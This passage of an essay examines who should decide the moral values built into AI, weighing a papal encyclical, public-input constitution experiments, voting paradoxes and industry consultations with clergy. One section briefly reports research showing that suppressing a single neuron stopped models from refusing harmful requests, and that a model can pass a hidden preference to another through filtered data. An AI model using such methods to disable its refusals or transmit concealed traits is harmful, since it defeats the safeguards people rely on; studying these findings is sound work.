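The third premise is a prediction, and competition might prove it wrong. If five companies build five different moral visions into their models, none becomes the default. But neither pupils nor the tenants a city ranks choose the software used on them. Deliberation alone would not protect them either, because a company could hold a public debate and ignore it. Umbrello's argument therefore requires deliberation that can change what the company does.

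Even if all three premises are true, they only describe what happens. To conclude that something is missing, we also have to believe that a small group should not set moral defaults for everyone, even if it sets them well. A few scholars write a dictionary and a few judges interpret a constitution, and hardly anybody thinks these arrangements are illegitimate. But nobody has to use the dictionary, and judges must give reasons for their rulings and hold office under laws that citizens can change. It is wrong for a few people to decide the morality of AI because other people have to live with a decision they can neither refuse nor overrule.

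### Whether the industry has confirmed the critique

Umbrello argues that AI companies have been publishing the same diagnosis themselves. He describes six papers and relies on five of them. If he is right, engineers could no longer dismiss the critique as an outsider's complaint.

Most of these papers address other questions. In 2025 Apple researchers gave AI models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles became complex enough, even when the researchers supplied the procedure for solving them. Today's models are far more capable. Another team tested seven models in 2026 and found it could stop them from refusing harmful requests by suppressing a single neuron, one of the small computing units in the network. In a study of what the researchers call subliminal learning, a model that preferred owls produced lists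 of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out any references to owls. Staff at Microsoft AI warned that people may become emotionally dependent on systems that merely seem conscious.

Umbrello calls each of these a structural failure, meaning one that more data or computing power is unlikely to fix. For example, he thinks a principled refusal would rest on a web of reasons, which a refusal that depends on one neuron lacks. He may be right, but even if the models solved every puzzle, kept refusing under attack, and passed on no hidden preferences, the company would still have decided what they refuse, and nobody outside it would have authorised the decision. Umbrello himself distinguishes the insufficiency critique from the claim that alignment fails technically, so technical failures cannot confirm the critique.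 The owl experiment even counts slightly against his second premise, since nobody determined the preference that the second model acquired.

The fifth paper is more relevant. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for the Anthropic Institute in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, and that each engineer was producing about eight times as much code as in 2024. Umbrello infers that fewer and fewer people decide what AI becomes, which would leave less and less room to consider alternatives even if Anthropic got every decision right. This inference does concern authority, but it is Umbrello's own, and a company whose engineers save time on code could spend that time consulting the public.

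He could have found better evidence elsewhere in the industry. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published two months before the encyclical, says the company does not want AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few". *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Liao and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, describes a growing consensus that developers should not be alone in deciding how language models behave. So people in the industry have accepted the principle, though a company can accept it and still write the rules itself.

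### Secular versions of the argument

In 2020, Gabriel reached a conclusion much like Leo's without using theology. He argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair, rather than to discover the true morality and program it into machines. Like Rawls, he expects moral disagreement to last, and he thinks that even somebody who had found the truth could not prove it to everyone else. Building it into a powerful technology anyway would, he argues, be a form of domination. He calls the problem of alignment "political not metaphysical", adapting a phrase of Rawls's.

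Gabriel considers three ways of finding such principles. In one, developers could start from what most people already accept, such as human rights. But the rights with the widest support, such as the right not to suffer violence, give little guidance about what an AI system should do when those rights are not at stake. Rights that give more guidance, such as a right to health care, have less support. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles that found agreement on words like "fairness" and "transparency" but substantial disagreement about what they mean. Companies wrote the largest share of these documents.

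We could instead imagine people choosing principles without knowing their own religion or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most. This is close to what Leo wants in the name of solidarity. Or people could debate the principles and vote on them. Gabriel thinks this can make the principles legitimate, because people have then actually endorsed them, while an imagined agreement shows only that they would have had reason to.

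In *Aligned with Whom* (2022), Anton Korinek, an economist, and Avital Balwit call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man builds a model to keep people using a social network, learns that it is making politics more polarised, and carries on. His model is directly aligned but socially misaligned. The same could be true of the ministry's asylum software, since it does what the ministry wants at the applicants' expense.

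Korinek and Balwit also explain why good intentions are not enough. A perfectly altruistic operator would try to do what society wants, but if he misjudged what that was, or if society changed its mind, he "would become a dictator". The danger is greatest where no democratic process can correct him. Umbrello's premises lack this reason. But Korinek and Balwit still judge an AI system by society's preferences, and Leo thinks those preferences can be bad. He would object to a video service that captured people's attention even if everyone were content with it.

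Some alignment researchers hope that a better method will settle whose values AI follows. A system might learn values by observing how people behave, so that no company would have to write them down. Gabriel replies that somebody must still choose whose behaviour to observe and whether to include people who behave badly. We also can't learn what people ought to do from studying what they do alone. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed the more ambitious goal of aligning AI with what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people we wish we were. Its great attraction is that nobody's present prejudices would be final.

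But somebody would have to decide what counts as an improvement. A Catholic may expect that people who knew more would be more likely to believe in God, and an atheist may expect the opposite. The improved people might also go on disagreeing, and then the system would need a rule for combining their wishes. If developers asked a model to reconcile them, it might produce a polished reconciliation even though real disagreement remains, a danger *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes. Alignment methods can help us examine possible answers and carry out the one we choose, but they cannot make the choice for us, because any method for finding humanity's values already includes a decision about whose views count and how much.

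### When an open process gives a wrong answer

Leo's condition in paragraph 107 combines open discussion with standards of social justice. If the condition is procedural, an open process is enough, whatever people decide. It could also be read as substantive, meaning that the values must also be true and an open process is at most a good way of finding them.

Umbrello's objection in the paper is procedural, since the only thing he says is missing is public deliberation. When Amundson interviewed him about the same paragraph in *AI's choice*, he made substantive claims. He said that "the decision is between objective moral values and relativism", and that the fullness of the truth is in the hands of the Catholic Church. A person could accept everything in his paper and reject both claims. Substantive views need not be religious, though. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) proposes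 five values as requirements for human existence: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. If the proposal is correct, a majority that votes against one of these values, such as truth, is wrong.

Suppose the government of a country where assisted dying is legal asks a citizens' panel how a public health chatbot should discuss it. The panel meets in public for several months and hears from doctors, disabled people and the Catholic bishops. Then 70 percent of its members vote that the chatbot should present assisted dying to terminally ill patients as one option alongside palliative care. The Church teaches that assisted dying is gravely wrong. The panel has done all that Leo asked on the procedural reading but has failed on the substantive one.

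A Catholic can partly reconcile the two readings by saying that the panel had the authority to decide and decided badly, as elected governments often do. But the Church holds that some questions are beyond the authority of any panel. John Paul II wrote in 1995 that democracy cannot be a substitute for morality, and that laws permitting the killing of innocent people do not bind anyone's conscience. Most liberals agree that some questions are off limits, since they would not let a majority use AI to enslave a minority, but they disagree with the Church about which ones. It is hard to see what could settle that disagreement, because another vote would assume the procedural reading and an appeal to moral truth would assume the substantive one.

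Gabriel raises a secular version of the bishops' worry. He points out that past societies accepted serious injustices and that we may be making similar errors, so tying AI too closely to present morality would be a mistake. This gives both sides a reason to keep the decision open to revision. The bishops could campaign for a new panel, and a Catholic clinic could ask for a version of the chatbot that leaves the option out, though they would still regard the chatbot as doing wrong in the meantime.

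### The companies' own documents

AI companies currently write the values themselves. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. It introduced a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers using written principles, and then a model, rather than a person, uses the same principles to pick the better of two answers. Anthropic's 2023 list of principles drew partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which explains Anthropic's reasoning to the model and relies more on character and judgement than on fixed rules.

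*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) defends written constitutions because the public can read and debate them, which nobody can do with thousands of separate choices by paid raters. Publishing a constitution therefore meets part of Leo's condition by making discussion possible, but it gives nobody outside the company the power to change anything. Companies also consult outsiders, including clergy, but decide for themselves what to do with the advice.

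OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised on 29 October 2026, has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models need to understand human values so they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. But the highest-level rules can come only from the Spec itself, and nobody outside OpenAI can override them.

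Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says that few people would disagree with the five values but that they often conflict. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious defect if we want to know whose values a model follows, because Leo and Sacks could both accept a list that includes honesty, care and human agency. We would learn what the list means only when its values conflict, for instance when an honest answer would frighten a sick man away from treatment.

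The new Spec rules out some kinds of imposition, stating that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides "what future society should choose". This restrains the model, but OpenAI still decides a good deal on society's behalf. For example, it cut back earlier guidance that the model should love humanity, in what it described as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style. Whether or not the cut was wise, OpenAI settled a moral question through an edit that most users of its models will never hear about. The company has invited the public to say where they disagree with the new Spec. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September.

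### Experiments in public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tested whether the public could write a constitution for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and rules that training could not put into effect, such as one requiring the AI to report illegal activity. That left 275 rules.

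Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement could therefore be popular overall and still be left out. Suppose the larger group contains two thirds of the participants, and 95 percent of it agrees with a statement, but only 60 percent of the smaller group does. Then 83 percent of all participants support the statement, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. The lowest score that got into the constitution was about 0.72.

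A sizeable minority could keep a statement out, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is not quite right to call the process a kind of majority rule. Small minorities had no such protection. A religion with 1 percent of the population would have had about ten participants, too few to form their own group. *Justice After Identity* points out that a model can reflect majority values and still place serious burdens on people like them.

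About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model scored about the same as Anthropic's in general knowledge (72.3 percent against 72.4) and mathematics (85.6 against 85.2). It showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. People who talked to both models found them about equally helpful and rated Anthropic's as more harmless, though that difference was barely significant.

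Surprisingly, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which would not express their own views. Anyone who wants AI to reflect the public's values has to decide whether it should express people's opinions or treat those opinions the way people want it to.

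The experiment shows that public input is feasible and can change a model without making it less capable. Whether the model followed the public's principles is unclear, because the researchers had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. The public also didn't decide how to resolve conflicts between principles. The researchers left this to the model, and say that such trade-offs will need much more human input. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

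Later projects have divided the work differently. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) has members of the public set broad objectives for conversations about mental health and has experts write the detailed rules. The result is a way of scoring a model's answers, not a retrained model. This division is sensible where the public knows what it wants but not how to get it, though an expert's rule can also include a moral choice. For an earlier revision of its Spec, OpenAI ran a pilot study with feedback from more than 1,000 users, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a separate survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. OpenAI said that respondents largely agreed with the Spec and that it had made some changes where they did not. In all these projects, participants gave advice, but the company or the researchers made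 the decisions.

### How a school tutor should treat religion

Even a company that promised to obey the public might find that the public had given it no clear instruction. Suppose a country buys one AI tutor for all its schools, and its parliament asks people how the tutor should respond when a pupil asks whether God exists. Under option A, it reports what the main religions and non-believers think. Under option B, it refers the pupil to her family. Under option C, it follows whatever setting the local school has chosen. People rank the options as follows:

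| Share of the public | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | A | B | C |
| 33% | B | C | A |
| 32% | C | A | B |

Each ranking makes sense. People who put A first may want every pupil to hear the same fair account and fear that some schools would use local settings to preach. People who put B first may think faith belongs to the family, and may trust their own school more than a national script. People who put C first want communities to decide, and may think the worst tutor is one that won't discuss religion at all.

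If the public votes on two options at a time, A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Whatever parliament chooses, about two thirds of the public would prefer some other option. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle like this. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is general. As Korinek and Balwit explain, if we require some mild conditions of fairness, no method short of dictatorship can always turn people's rankings into a consistent ranking for society.

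Parliament can still reach a decision, but the result depends on how it counts the votes. If people vote only for their first choice, A wins with 35 percent. If they approve their top two, B wins with 68 percent, against 67 for A and 65 for C. If parliament holds a vote between A and B and then matches the winner against C, C wins. An official who knew people's rankings could determine the winner by choosing the procedure.

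The scoring method from the 2023 experiment would not help. If the software grouped people by their ranking, and everyone approved of only their top two options, each option would have one group entirely against it and would score zero. The constitution would then contain no rule on the subject. The tutor would still have to answer the pupil, and it would probably give the answer that the company's training had made most likely.

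The numbers come from an invented case, and real opinion often does not form a circle. Discussion can also change the rankings. Some parents who put B first might move A up after reading what the tutor says about their religion. But the example shows how little "shared standards" may settle. People with all three rankings could agree that the tutor must not mock a pupil's faith, misstate what a religion teaches, or try to convert her. Korinek and Balwit call this kind of agreement a partial ordering, because it ranks some options and leaves others unranked. It places a tutor that mocks religion below A, B and C, but parliament cannot use it to choose among those three. To make that choice, people need a procedure whose result they will accept when they lose.

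Subsidiarity favours letting each school decide, and Korinek and Balwit expect smaller groups to agree more easily. If people who put A first mostly live in the cities and people who put B first mostly live in the countryside, each group can have the tutor it wants, and far fewer people will have to live with a rule they dislike. But letting each school decide is option C, which 68 percent of the public ranks below B, so Parliament can't present it as a neutral way of avoiding the dispute. And if a town has the same mix of opinion as the country, its school board will face the same circle.

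A town's majority can also be hard on people who disagree with it. Suppose 90 percent of the parents at a school are evangelical Christians, and they set the tutor to teach that Jesus rose from the dead. A Muslim pupil there would have less protection than under A. As in the housing case, national law could set minimum protections, in this case by requiring every setting to describe other religions accurately and let families opt out. The company also has some power, because schools can choose only from the settings it offers.

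Some decisions about AI cannot be made locally, so people who disagree will have to live under the same rule. A school can choose how its AI tutor talks about God without much affecting the next town, but if one town's model will help anybody design a virus, every other town is in danger. Gabriel adds that advanced AI may resemble the internet, whose basic design has shaped its use everywhere, even where governments have tried to adapt it.

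## How engineers and AI companies have responded

Engineers have to build values into an AI product, whoever chooses those values. Many developers told to design for solidarity would be unfamiliar with Leo's sense of the word. In *Bringing Religious Values Into Design*, Conwill, Scheirer and colleagues (2026) gave theologians and software engineers the same task to see how much this matters.

### Theologians and engineers on the same designs

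Eight participants had doctorates in theology, specialised in Catholic social teaching and knew little about software. The other eight worked in the technology industry, had no strong religious affiliation and knew little or nothing about the teaching. All 16 received a handout that explained six principles, including human dignity, solidarity and subsidiarity, in a few sentences each. They also received descriptions of 12 designs, seven for social media and five for chatbots. An interviewer asked which designs, if any, they would use to support each principle, and why.

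One of the designs lets people see why a platform recommends something to them, and change or switch off the recommendations. All eight theologians said it served human dignity, but only three engineers did. When explaining their social media choices for dignity, six theologians and one engineer talked about protecting users' agency, which the handout did not mention. Seven theologians and two engineers connected solidarity with a chatbot that answers consistently in different languages, and six theologians and one engineer connected it with one that does not pretend to be human. One theologian said that treating AI like a person indirectly undermines solidarity between actual people.

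Elsewhere the groups mostly agreed. For example, all 16 associated subsidiarity with online communities that stay small and local. The researchers compared the groups on 72 combinations of a principle and a design, and only the differences over recommendations, languages and humanlike chatbots reached conventional statistical significance. With that many comparisons, chance alone could easily produce one or two such differences. A more telling difference is that the theologians picked more designs on average for every principle, for both social media and chatbots.

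The researchers conclude that the theologians understood the principles more broadly than the engineers, not that the engineers misunderstood them. This seems right about agency but explains less well why the theologians picked more designs. One engineer said that a developer working from a principle can choose only one or two, "otherwise you're going to do it poorly". She was planning a product, while the theologians were saying where a principle might apply. The researchers also interviewed a historian of Catholic social teaching by mistake. She understood the principles much as the theologians did but connected almost none of the designs with them, explaining that historians try to keep to what a text originally meant.

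Theologians and engineers working on the same team could easily misread each other. A theologian who approves five features may mean only that all five are relevant, while an engineer hears a list of things to build by a deadline. If the engineer then picks one, the theologian may think the engineer has missed the point.

Misunderstanding subsidiarity could lead to a more serious mistake. When discussing chatbots, four theologians but only one engineer said that the principle can require a higher authority, such as a company that builds ethical limits into its model, to protect people. A developer who thought subsidiarity meant only decentralisation might let every user switch those limits off.

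The study cannot show whether engineers would invent good designs, because they chose from a list that earlier researchers had written to express these principles, and recognising a suitable design is easier than thinking of one. All but one of the participants lived in the United States, whereas an engineer in Europe might already know subsidiarity from EU law. The researchers advise involving religious experts throughout a project, not just at the start to define terms. Despite the study's limits, this advice makes sense if theologians and engineers mean different things by choosing a feature.

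### What a feature leaves out

The social media designs came from an earlier study by Conwill and colleagues, *Design Patterns for the Common Good*. They examined which features of X, TikTok, BeReal, Gmail and Discord upheld or violated each principle. A TikTok feed, for instance, never ends as an email does, so it takes more attention than it needs. They used comparisons like this to derive a design that favours chats over feeds. The 24 technologists who assessed the designs generally thought they expressed the principles, though 18 of the assessors were Catholic.

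In *Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?*, Lad, Conwill and Scheirer (2026) used the same method to produce the five chatbot designs and asked 13 technologists whether each would do more good than harm. They scored each design by subtracting the negative answers from the positive ones and dividing by 13. A design for reinforcing human rights in a model scored highest, at 0.92, with twelve positive answers and none negative. A design that limits how much text a model considers at once, partly to save energy, scored lowest, at 0.46.

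Even people who liked the designs saw problems. One pointed out that a police investigator may need to ask about dark subjects that a cautious model refuses to discuss. Another feared that using English data to improve answers in other languages would introduce American assumptions. A third suspected that reminding users they are talking to a computer might make them trust it more. One engineer also objected that "my set of ethics might be different from someone else's", which again raises the question of which ethical framework to use.

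Principles lose much of their meaning when designers turn them into features. In Catholic social teaching, participation is a right and duty to take part in society. In the catalogue of designs, it becomes, among other things, a rule that hides other people's posts until the user has posted something. The service would get more posts, but its users would have no more say in how the company runs it. For chatbots, subsidiarity becomes a set of controls that let users adjust how the model writes. Leo wants communities to help choose the standards, and letting a school make its AI tutor's answers less random does not give it that role.

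Conwill and colleagues made their largest omission before they designed anything. They started with eight principles and dropped two, the rights of workers and a principle called rights and responsibilities, because these applied only to how a company organises itself. That is reasonable for a catalogue of screen designs, but it leaves out the people who label data and would also leave out the insurance clerks. Even if the ministry's asylum software disclosed that it was a machine and worked in forty languages, the woman whose claim it refuses would have the same complaint.

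An engineer may fairly answer that she doesn't run the company and can't change who owns it, but she can stop it from sending a pointless notification tonight. Principles help users only if they affect the product, and this is the best argument for the method. But a company that sells advertising loses money whenever a user puts the phone down, so her manager may overrule her. The researchers themselves say that Catholic principles require, among other things, avoiding business models based on attention, which an engineer can't achieve by changing notification settings.

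### Olah's speech at the Vatican

At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical in May, Chris Olah said that every frontier AI lab, including his own, works under pressures that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026). He listed the need to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, and the older pressures of pride and ambition. He thinks good intentions do not remove these influences, so he asked for informed critics outside the industry and for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

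Olah then put three questions to the Church. The first was about the global poor. AI may displace labour on a very large scale while a handful of wealthy countries develop it, and he said nobody has a mechanism for sharing the gains across borders. The second was what flourishing would look like for people and families once AI is everywhere, which he said a lab cannot answer. The third was what AI models are, given the internal states his team keeps finding in them.

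The first two questions are about goals, and Leo had spent much of the encyclical on them. None of the three is about who should have authority over the models or whether companies should build more powerful ones. Olah said that "if this technology is coming, it must go well", but did not mention the people who are deciding that it will come.

Olah's concession is more useful to Leo than his questions because it supports the claim that AI companies need outside checks, and it comes from someone with a large financial interest in denying that. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone at least as far. Wagman (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", and reports his view that AI leaders, including himself, should not be the ones to decide the technology's future. But a critic is not much of a check if companies are free to ignore it.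 Olah asked the Church to tell the labs when they are failing, and did not say what should happen if a lab disagrees.

### Whom the companies consulted

According to Newport, the University of Notre Dame philosopher Meghan Sullivan joined a closed-door meeting at the Vatican in autumn 2025 with religious thinkers, academics and leading figures from the technology industry. The best-documented consultation took place in March 2026, when Anthropic invited about 15 Christians to its headquarters for two days. They came from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business. The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) draws on accounts of the meeting from four participants, including Sullivan, the ethicist Brian Green and Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley.

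Anthropic's staff wanted advice on Claude's moral and spiritual formation, including how it should talk to people who are grieving or may harm themselves, and what attitude it should take to being shut down. The group also discussed whether a chatbot could be a "child of God". One anonymous participant said that most of the discussion time went to the team that studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models. The participant also said that some of the staff did not want to rule out that they were making a creature to whom they owed a moral duty, while others did not find this a useful way to think.

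Green said the meeting was the first of a planned series with different religious and philosophical traditions. Anthropic and OpenAI also took part in a discussion called the Faith-AI Covenant, with Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint leaders. According to Conwill and colleagues, the discussion's aim was to find universal ethical standards.

Other companies went to Rome for a narrower purpose. On 29 April 2026, representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon met Leo briefly during a visit about protecting children from AI. They then spent hours at the French embassy to the Holy See with Paolo Ruffini, the Vatican's head of communications. *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo* (2026), which draws on interviews with seven people, calls this and other meetings "a quiet lobbying push" before the encyclical. If the companies hoped for a gentler letter, the published text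 would have disappointed them. But nobody outside the Vatican can compare it with the drafts, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies got anything removed.

The Post's account of the March summit mentions no resulting change to Claude or to Anthropic's policies. Anthropic had published Claude's constitution two months earlier, so the summit cannot have influenced that version. Changes may still follow, and a company might revise its training after such a meeting without announcing it. That would help users, but outsiders would have no way to know that the clergy had made a difference.

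### Mockery, silence and reading groups

Much of the industry was less interested. In November 2025 Pope Leo XIV wrote on X that people who build AI should make moral discernment a fundamental part of their work. This was a very mild request, since the post did not ask for a law or a pause. The investor Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, which he deleted after a backlash.

The encyclical got a cooler reception in Silicon Valley than in the press. RealClearReligion summed up the local reaction in the title of its article *At the Epicenter of A.I., Pope Leo’s Warnings Are Dismissed* (2026). In an interview with Angelus News (2026), Father Philip Larrey, a Boston College philosopher who has spent years introducing technology executives to Church leaders, discussed why the Valley had been slow to react. Leo may find indifference harder to overcome than the attacks from Sacks and Thiel,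 because those critics have at least paid attention to the encyclical.

Some people came to support the encyclical, or took an interest in it, only later. McLellan (2026) reports in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that Gates endorsed it in August. By November, people who work on AI were meeting to read it together. Dulle (2026), in *Tech industry workers gather to read Pope Leo’s A.I. encyclical*, describes three such events, which drew industry insiders of various religions and of none.

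These readers could matter more than the executives. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, so a company has to take some notice if they refuse to work on a project. But reading a letter together is a much smaller step than refusing work. The events are also part of a wider religious revival in the industry, which people join for mixed reasons. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* relays a report that rank-and-file technology workers are turning to Christianity for community, answers to questions that AI raises, and networking opportunities.

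### Do the meetings give companies moral cover?

A sceptic will say that a company invites priests to dinner to gain respectability. The meeting makes the company look humble and thoughtful, lets the priests feel consulted, and persuades lawmakers who might have regulated the company that it is already acting responsibly. According to Green, some of the Christians at Anthropic's summit had a similar worry and wondered at first whether the company wanted political allies. Anthropic had reason to want them, since the Trump administration had blocked government departments and contractors from using its technology after the two sides fell out over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

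Anthropic's place at the launch of the encyclical is the hardest case. Fortune (2026) called Olah, a self-declared atheist and a billionaire, "a curious speaker" for the occasion. The National Catholic Reporter noted that some estimates value his company at about $900 billion. It also reported that one Vatican official admitted the invitation was unusual but said people should take it as a sign of how seriously Leo wants to engage the world. Anthropic's competitors did not get a seat beside the pope, so anyone who saw the photograph without reading the encyclical could reasonably have thought that the Church favoured the company.

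Olah's remarks there count against at least the crude form of the charge. A company that only wanted a blessing would not normally send someone to tell a hall full of cardinals that it might fail to do the right thing. But people tend to trust someone who admits a weakness, so even a sincere admission can help shield a company from criticism.

All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post thought Anthropic sincerely wanted outside views to make its AI more beneficial. Green added, "Do they have blind spots? Yes. That's exactly why they want us there." McGuire said he took part because the developers don't fully know what the thing they are growing will turn out to be, and "we've got to build ethical thinking into the machine". If he and others stayed away, the engineers would still have to decide what Claude says to a widow, but without help from anyone who has sat with hundreds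 of them.

That is a strong reason to go. But McGuire wants the model to be more moral, and Leo thinks that is not enough if a few people decide what "moral" means. A company that chooses its advisers, sets the agenda and decides afterwards what to keep is still among those few. McGuire could accept all this and still think the widow should get a better answer.

The participants are also not ideal witnesses on this question. They can judge whether their hosts were sincere, but a meeting can shield a sincere company from criticism as easily as a cynical one, and people who thought the exercise was a sham were less likely to accept the invitation. Anthropic's record doesn't settle the matter either. Its refusal to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance brought a surge of new customers, but it also cost the company government business, and there are less expensive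 ways to improve a company's image.

A better test would be whether the company ever accepts advice it would rather not take. For example, the clergy might tell Anthropic that lonely people are using Claude in place of friends, and that the company should end long evening conversations even though subscribers enjoy them. If Anthropic did so, or published its reasons for refusing, the meetings would be more than cover. The participants' accounts in the Post describe no such case, so neither the charge nor the defence has been proved.

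### Did AI help to write the encyclical?

Within days of the launch, Linch, a writer whom Häggström cites, argued that Anthropic's part in the encyclical might have been larger than anybody intended. In *Claude, Author of the Humanitas*, Linch claims that AI, probably Claude, wrote significant portions of the text. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, did a related analysis of the Italian version and suggested some of Linch's tests.

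Linch first looked at the encyclical's style. It has 127 long dashes, which AI models are known to overuse. Francis's recent documents use a shorter dash instead. *Fratelli Tutti*, his 2020 encyclical, has 46 of these and is one and a half times as long, so Leo's letter uses dashes about four times as often. The letter also contains the word "genuinely", which Claude uses often, nine times, against at most three in the other encyclicals Linch checked. Groups of three parallel phrases are common in it too, but Linch concedes that Benedict XVI used many more of them than Francis did, and one reader replied that preachers learn to speak in threes.

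The main evidence comes from Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 11 percent of the first 20 paragraphs, and most strongly paragraphs 7 and 8, which include a sentence about "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". It classified the openings of earlier encyclicals and Leo's own speech at the launch as human-written. The Verge's *Did the Pope use AI to write about the dangers of AI?* adds that another person tested the text section by section and found 62 percent of the first chapter flagged.

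Translators might have used AI where the authors did not. To check, Linch ran the Italian text through Pangram, which flagged even more of it as AI-generated. Linch then had three AI models translate a passage of *Fratelli Tutti* from Italian into English, and Pangram classified all three translations as human-written. So AI translation alone probably does not explain the result, though one passage is a small sample.

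Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI. Its false alarm rate was about 2 percent in one test on magazine articles and almost zero in a test on Italian texts. At a rate of 2 percent per 200-word passage, a 42,300-word encyclical would produce about four false alarms, far fewer than the number of flagged passages the testers found. But this estimate assumes that the errors are independent. If one Vatican drafter writes in the smooth, balanced way that AI models do, the program could be wrong about every paragraph he wrote.

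The older encyclicals are an imperfect control, because they have been online for years and Pangram's makers may have used them as examples of human writing. The launch speech is a better control because it was new, but somebody else may have drafted it. Other recent documents from the same Vatican offices would be the most useful comparison.

Snopes, a fact-checking site, traced the rumour to Linch's post and The Verge's report on it. The Vatican does not appear to have responded publicly. The best-known denial came from Christopher Hale, a Catholic writer, who said that the first drafts were written with pen and paper. Even if he is right, an official could have used AI on a later draft. Linch guesses that a few officials did, but that most, probably including Leo, did not. On this evidence, it is fairly likely that somebody used AI on parts of the text. The evidence that the AI was Claude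 is much weaker, and Linch is only moderately confident that it was.

Linch also lists the sentence in paragraph 107 about "the moralization of machines" among those that sounded artificial. If Claude helped write that sentence, it helped phrase the Church's main objection to Anthropic's work. This would embarrass the Vatican, but it would not make the objection stronger or weaker.

### Words, process and product

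So far, the industry has responded mostly by stating its agreement. Olah, Amodei and Gates have all endorsed some of what Leo says, and the companies that signed the Rome Call had endorsed its principles years earlier. These statements are well documented because they are public, but they require little of the people who make them. Olah's and Amodei's carry more risk than most, since anyone who wants to regulate Anthropic can now quote them.

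There is some evidence of change in whom companies consult. Anthropic has brought clergy into discussions with its senior researchers and plans to do the same with other traditions. Sullivan said that a year earlier she would not have called Anthropic a company that cares about religious ethics. But the companies still decide how their models behave, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given a religious body or any other outside group a vote.

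There is very little evidence of changes in products. The designs based on Catholic social teaching are still proposals, and Lad and colleagues plan to try building the most popular one, on human rights, as the next step in their research. Anthropic's limits on military use resemble what Leo wants, but the company adopted them before he published the encyclical and may have reached them independently. The clearest case of outsiders changing a model is still the principle on disability rights that Anthropic took from its 2023 experiment, but it came from a sample of the American public. To show that its religious advisers had a similar effect, Anthropic could publish Claude's guidance on grief from before they came alongside the current version.

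## How policymakers have responded

Politicians have praised Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* much more than they have acted on it, and most of the bills its admirers connect with it predate it. To judge its influence, we therefore need to ask whether each speech, letter or law would have been different without the encyclical.

### What Washington said

The most prominent praise came from JD Vance, the US vice president, who became a Catholic in 2019. In an interview published the day after the encyclical, he told NBC News that it "sounds very profound", though he had read only "bits and pieces" of it (Scanlon, *Vance says Pope Leo’s new encyclical ‘sounds very profound’*, 2026). He also said that if we get through the AI age successfully, it will be largely because the pope and the Church provided moral leadership, according to *Vance hails Pope Leo’s AI encyclical as ‘profound’* (2026).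 He had already said in May 2025 that the US government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that the Church was (Devan Patel, *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

This praise commits Vance to very little. He can admire everything Leo writes without changing what he does, as long as he limits the Church to morality and treats policy as the government's job. He drew roughly this line earlier in 2026, when he and Leo disagreed over the Iran war. He told Fox News that the Vatican should "stick to matters of morality" and leave American public policy to the president, according to PBS's *Vance says Pope Leo should be careful when talking about religion*. He soon softened this, saying he welcomed Leo's comments even when he disagreed. But Leo does not accept the division. When a government signs a contract for software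 that can refuse a woman asylum, it answers the moral question of whether software may do so.

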